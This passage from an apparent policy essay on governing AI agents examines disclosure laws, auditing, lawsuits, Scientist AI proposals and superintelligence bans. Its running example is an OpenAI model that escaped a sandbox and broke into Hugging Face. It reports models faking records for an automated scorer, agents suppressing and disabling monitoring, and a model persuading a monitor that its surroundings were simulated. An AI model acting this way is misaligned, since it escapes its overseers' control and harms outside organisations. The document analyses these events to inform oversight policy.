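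Companies still pause work sometimes. KQED reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to a public code-sharing site. Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, as it did when it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations in July.

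### What disclosure laws can compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

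SB 53 does not set a standard for the framework itself. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they are less likely to break a vague promise.

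The state also has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine equals about 53 minutes of revenue. If the developer expected the state to discover one in ten concealed violations, it would expect to pay an average of $100,000 in fines for each one it concealed. It would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

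Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. About nine weeks passed between the first note on the OpenAI agents' message board and the end of the Hugging Face break-in, so all of this could have happened between two summaries.

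California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent. But loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (DWT, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and the state said it did not meet the threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

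LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the answer far from clear, because one of the four kinds of reportable incident requires no harm. This kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce this behaviour, and KQED takes the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would still have to show that faking records for an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

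New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But LawAI notes that New York and Illinois both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, and a shorter deadline does not help if nobody has to report the incident.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes similar uncertainty in the European Union about which events developers must report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

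In November 2026 the expert panel advising California's governor proposed that developers report more kinds of incident, and within 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to report what its responders found on June 27 and July 5 by June 29 and July 7, before the attack on Hugging Face began. Both changes would have been needed to set those deadlines, because neither discovery involved an injury.

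OpenAI, through Lehane, has proposed requiring companies to notify anyone whose security their models break through during development or evaluation, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or data. This duty would have covered Hugging Face, but OpenAI connected its agents to that break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. The duty would therefore do little unless companies also monitor their models well enough to identify the victims.

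### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem long before their company reports it. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, relying partly on news reports that cited people familiar with the company's model training. Those people described staff struggling to keep up with data from several simultaneous evaluations.

SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, and requires them to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. However, the protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains a package service and notices strange messages in it might not qualify.

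The law protects reports to managers and the authorities, but not to journalists. The California panel wants to extend it to contractors and former employees. That would help, particularly because former employees can no longer be fired for reporting, but it would not cover the engineer unless legislators also stopped limiting the law to safety staff.

### Who chooses the auditor

An outside auditor could check a developer's claims without waiting for an employee to come forward. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems. The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer that never asks for an assessment faces no penalty. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors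 and sets standards for their independence and integrity. These laws may make auditors more trustworthy, but they do not require developers to give auditors access.

Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, which has a good reputation for independence, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

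The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had similar limits. Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the request for OpenAI's logs, complained that OpenAI picked the investigators, gave them six days of supervised access and restricted them to events between June 26 and July 13. Those dates excluded the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The California panel recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that an auditor could deliver bad news without risking its next contract. A field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, supports this idea. Auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund reported pollution more truthfully than auditors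 chosen by the factories, and the factories with assigned auditors then polluted less. The experiment also included checks on the auditors' work, so assignment alone may achieve less. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to escape a sandbox.

The panel wants independent testing to be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The testing would cover unreleased models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A timed demonstration in spring 2026 might have revealed that OpenAI had no tool for halting evaluations across the company.

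Anthropic, which backed SB 53 in 2025, said it was encouraged by the panel's work on independent evaluation. OpenAI supports SB 813 and AB 1405 and wants Congress to make independent assessment mandatory. Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, although Fortune (2025) reported that the company did not endorse the bill. He acknowledges that OpenAI now backs some bills it previously did not. A developer gives up little by supporting a voluntary framework, so its position on state-assigned auditors will be better evidence of its commitment.

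### What officials obtained from OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, state and federal officials tried several ways of holding OpenAI to account.

| Action in 2026 | What it could compel | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, August 3 | Nothing directly, but destroying evidence afterwards could bring court sanctions | A formal warning to keep records |
| Letter from 29 House members, August 10 | Nothing | A reply that pointed to published reports, without the logs |
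| Alabama's subpoena, August | Documents and answers, through a court if necessary | A public promise of a technical report for the authorities |
| California's lawsuit, November 16 | Changes in practice and surrender of profits, if the state wins | No ruling yet |

In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. Only a court could have forced OpenAI to stop the evaluations. The demand to preserve records may prove more valuable, since logs that OpenAI keeps can still become evidence years later.

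The House members asked for the logs and for answers to 23 questions by August 24. OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar called the reply insufficient and listed missing information, including how often models had reached the internet without permission, which safeguards OpenAI's framework had required, and what instructions and scoring incentives the models had received. OpenAI also did not name any government agency it had informed, although a spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company was in touch with law enforcement.

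Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and defying one can be a crime. Every member who signed the letter is a Democrat. Their party takes control of the House in January 2027, so House committees could then demand the logs.

Alabama already has that kind of power under its consumer protection laws. In response to the state's investigation, OpenAI said it would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI published a report on August 26, but the subpoena may not have been the reason, since the company was already conducting a review.

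### Lawsuits and insurance

One of the two main claims in California's lawsuit is that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety and security, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This claim uses the company's promises as evidence against it, but as with SB 53, a company can protect itself by promising less.

The other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably endangers the public. A company cannot escape this claim by withdrawing a promise, so it is the more useful of the two for enforcing safety. But it may be slow. California's best-known nuisance case against manufacturers, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Calculating the profits OpenAI would have to surrender would also be difficult, because the company never sold the main model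 involved in the attack.

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies' systems. But *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had more warnings and that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The state's case also draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If lawsuits use companies' own disclosures as evidence against them, companies will be tempted to publish less. This is a strong reason to make incident reports compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent.

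Consumer protection law can bring larger penalties than SB 53. In a separate case over ChatGPT, Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion.

Insurance could make developers pay for risk through yearly premiums, rather than face only the distant threat of a court judgment. If an insurer expects a 5% chance each year of a break-in that costs $100 million, the expected annual loss is $5 million. If better sandboxes halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by about $2.5 million. The insurer could also require audits and refuse to pay if the developer had lied about its safeguards. That saving would matter to a startup, but very little to a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

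SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance. Insurers have little record of past losses from which to set a price, and some are withdrawing. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The shop with the refund agent could then lose cover for the agent's mistakes, even though it has no control over how the developer trained the model.

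## Should some kinds of agent not be built at all?

Some researchers and politicians think it is safer not to build certain systems than to rely on fines, lawsuits and shutdown orders, which deal with agents that already exist. They argue that nobody then has to take a power away from an agent. They disagree about whether to limit an agent's goals, its abilities or its control over its own work.

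### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the developer's code only displays the model's answer. At higher levels, the model picks a tool and, above that, decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Feng and colleagues instead rank agents by the user's role.

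Below the top level of autonomy, the developer decides which functions exist and can block, for example, all messages to third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create a function that nobody anticipated, so the developer no longer knows what to block. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security rise as people hand over control. They found that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and a few other values, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

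Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and an irreversible act. But those people could check the warning against other systems, while a clerk approving a refund may have only the agent's account of the case.

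The ranking also leaves out what an agent can access. A refund agent that can't write code but has an unlimited payment credential could do more damage than a coding agent on an isolated computer. The claim that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit is hard to defend now that programmers use agents that write and run code for hours. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this by defining full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a working sandbox would not qualify. OpenAI thought it had such a sandbox in July 2026, 17 months after the paper appeared, but its agents broke into Hugging Face, where all four authors worked.

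### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI that is intelligent but has no goals. This "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, favouring those that are short and fit the data well. A second part would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

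Language models learn partly by imitating what people write, and may pick up goals such as pleasing people or surviving. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain the writing. It would record as fact that a customer wrote "my kettle arrived broken", then consider possible explanations, such as that the kettle was broken or that the customer wanted free money. In principle, this approach addresses what went wrong when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

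Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule, and block the action if that chance exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the shop requires "photographic proof" of damage and a customer sends a blurry picture. There is a 90% chance that the rule allows any photo and a 10% chance that it requires a clear one, in which case this photo has a 70% chance of failing. Weighting the two readings by their probability gives a 7% chance of a violation. Bengio and colleagues suggest a more cautious test that counts a breach of any plausible reading as a violation, which gives 70%. With a threshold of 10%, the first method allows the refund and the second blocks it. The cautious method suits an agent that could cause a disaster, but it would send many kettle cases back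 to the clerk.

Small risks add up over a long task, so keeping the total risk over 1,000 actions to about 1% would mean limiting each action to a risk of about 0.001%. Estimating probabilities that small is much harder than recognising an obviously bad action.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the near term and to train a Scientist AI from scratch in the long term. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which the nonprofit needs to train and test the core components at scale. LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals.

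That argument, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), depends on a rule about training. Developers may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its answers. A predictor that manipulated its users would then gain nothing in training. The central result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

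Here R is the largest share, before training, of dangerous predictors among those with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be closer to 1%, because a predictor that misjudged one kind of flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors from that one flaw.

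Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true in a hospital. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built on top of the predictor.

Businesses may find the training rule hard to follow. It forbids choosing between versions based on their results in use, but companies routinely drop versions that customers dislike.

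### How easily a predictor becomes an agent

Someone could turn the predictor into an agent by running it in a loop: asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility. They reply that the design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, and that preventing misuse also takes security, laws and technical guardrails. Since the predictor keeps no memory between questions, somebody has to build the loop on purpose, in code that others can inspect.

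This is a good answer for a careful developer, who would know where the agent's goal came from. It offers little protection against a thief, because the loop is short and easy to write, so the weights of a powerful Scientist AI would need as much protection as those of any other model. The temptation to add the loop will also be strong, because customers pay for finished work. LawZero is itself now researching agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

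Predictions can also change the world without any loop. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for a forecast that assumes nobody will act on it. This excludes the predictor's influence from the question, but the answer may be wrong once people read it and act on it.

### Proposals for a legal halt

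In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support. Signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban*. The sponsors of a March 2026 bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres quoted the call in their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

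A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

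The first definition may already cover products on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The definition would also ban a Scientist AI that outperformed human scientists, even if it had no goals, but permit a weaker agent with complete freedom to act. A ban based on both ability and autonomy would fit the danger better.

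Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause. Cappelletti (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

The bill also comes close to limiting AI that designs its own successors. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would prohibit three "precursor" traits in AI: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

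One worry about self-improvement is that it could leave too little time for checks. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The fourth would take six weeks, which is shorter than a two-month safety review. A flaw in one model could also affect the design of the next before anyone found it.

The phrase "modifying its own functions" describes this danger poorly. It might cover a coding agent that edits its own settings file, but not a model that designs a separate successor. A narrower rule could require people to review any large AI-designed training run before it starts. That would slow developers down without banning every agent that helps with research.

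### Competition, verification and lost benefits

The most common argument against a halt is that a rival would carry on. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

A simple example shows when this argument works. Suppose two countries can each race or pause. Winning alone is worth 10, losing costs 10, and if both race they come out even on average. Each country that races also adds a 10% chance of a disaster that costs both countries 50. The results for the first country are:

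| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country pauses | 0 | −15 |
| First country races | 5 | −10 |

Each country scores 5 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up at −10, when both could have had 0 by pausing. An agreement to pause would help them both, but each would gain by cheating. If the harm from a disaster were greater than 100, a country would do better to pause even if its rival raced. Much of the disagreement about a pause is therefore about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

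An agreement needs inspections because the parties can gain by cheating. Inspectors can look for very large training runs, which occupy many chips for weeks or months. Autonomy is much harder to check, because a developer can remove an approval step by changing a line of the scaffold, and the data centre will look the same from outside. Countries could therefore verify a limit on training more easily than a ban on fully autonomous agents.

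A halt would also delay benefits, including the medical breakthroughs that Casar says he wants from AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that much scientific work doesn't need general agents, and point to systems that predict the shapes of proteins. That argument is persuasive for generating hypotheses and choosing experiments, but less so for work that depends on acting quickly, such as repairing software before attackers exploit a flaw.

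### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence is near and needs exceptional measures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They argue that organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to learn from accidents.

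They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketing request from a fraudulent one, so they would rely more on email filters and browsers for defence. They also worry that restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' safeguards.

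The Hugging Face break-in supports the case for resilience, because Hugging Face's own detection system found the attack before OpenAI did. But it also weakens the argument about slow adoption. The research model that led the attack had no customers, so other organisations' caution about using AI did not protect them. Stronger defences are worth having on either view, but they are not enough to justify letting developers build anything they can.

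### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they agreed in Washington to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In its published account of those talks, China said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

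Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

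Voice of America reported in November that this military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to a December article by Catherine Thorbecke, China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that is a general principle. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

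Without a written text of the agreement, neither side can show that the other has breached it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The word "major" could exclude a drone strike or a cyberattack, and "involved" could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour. Nothing reported from the three meetings limits what AI developers in either country may build.
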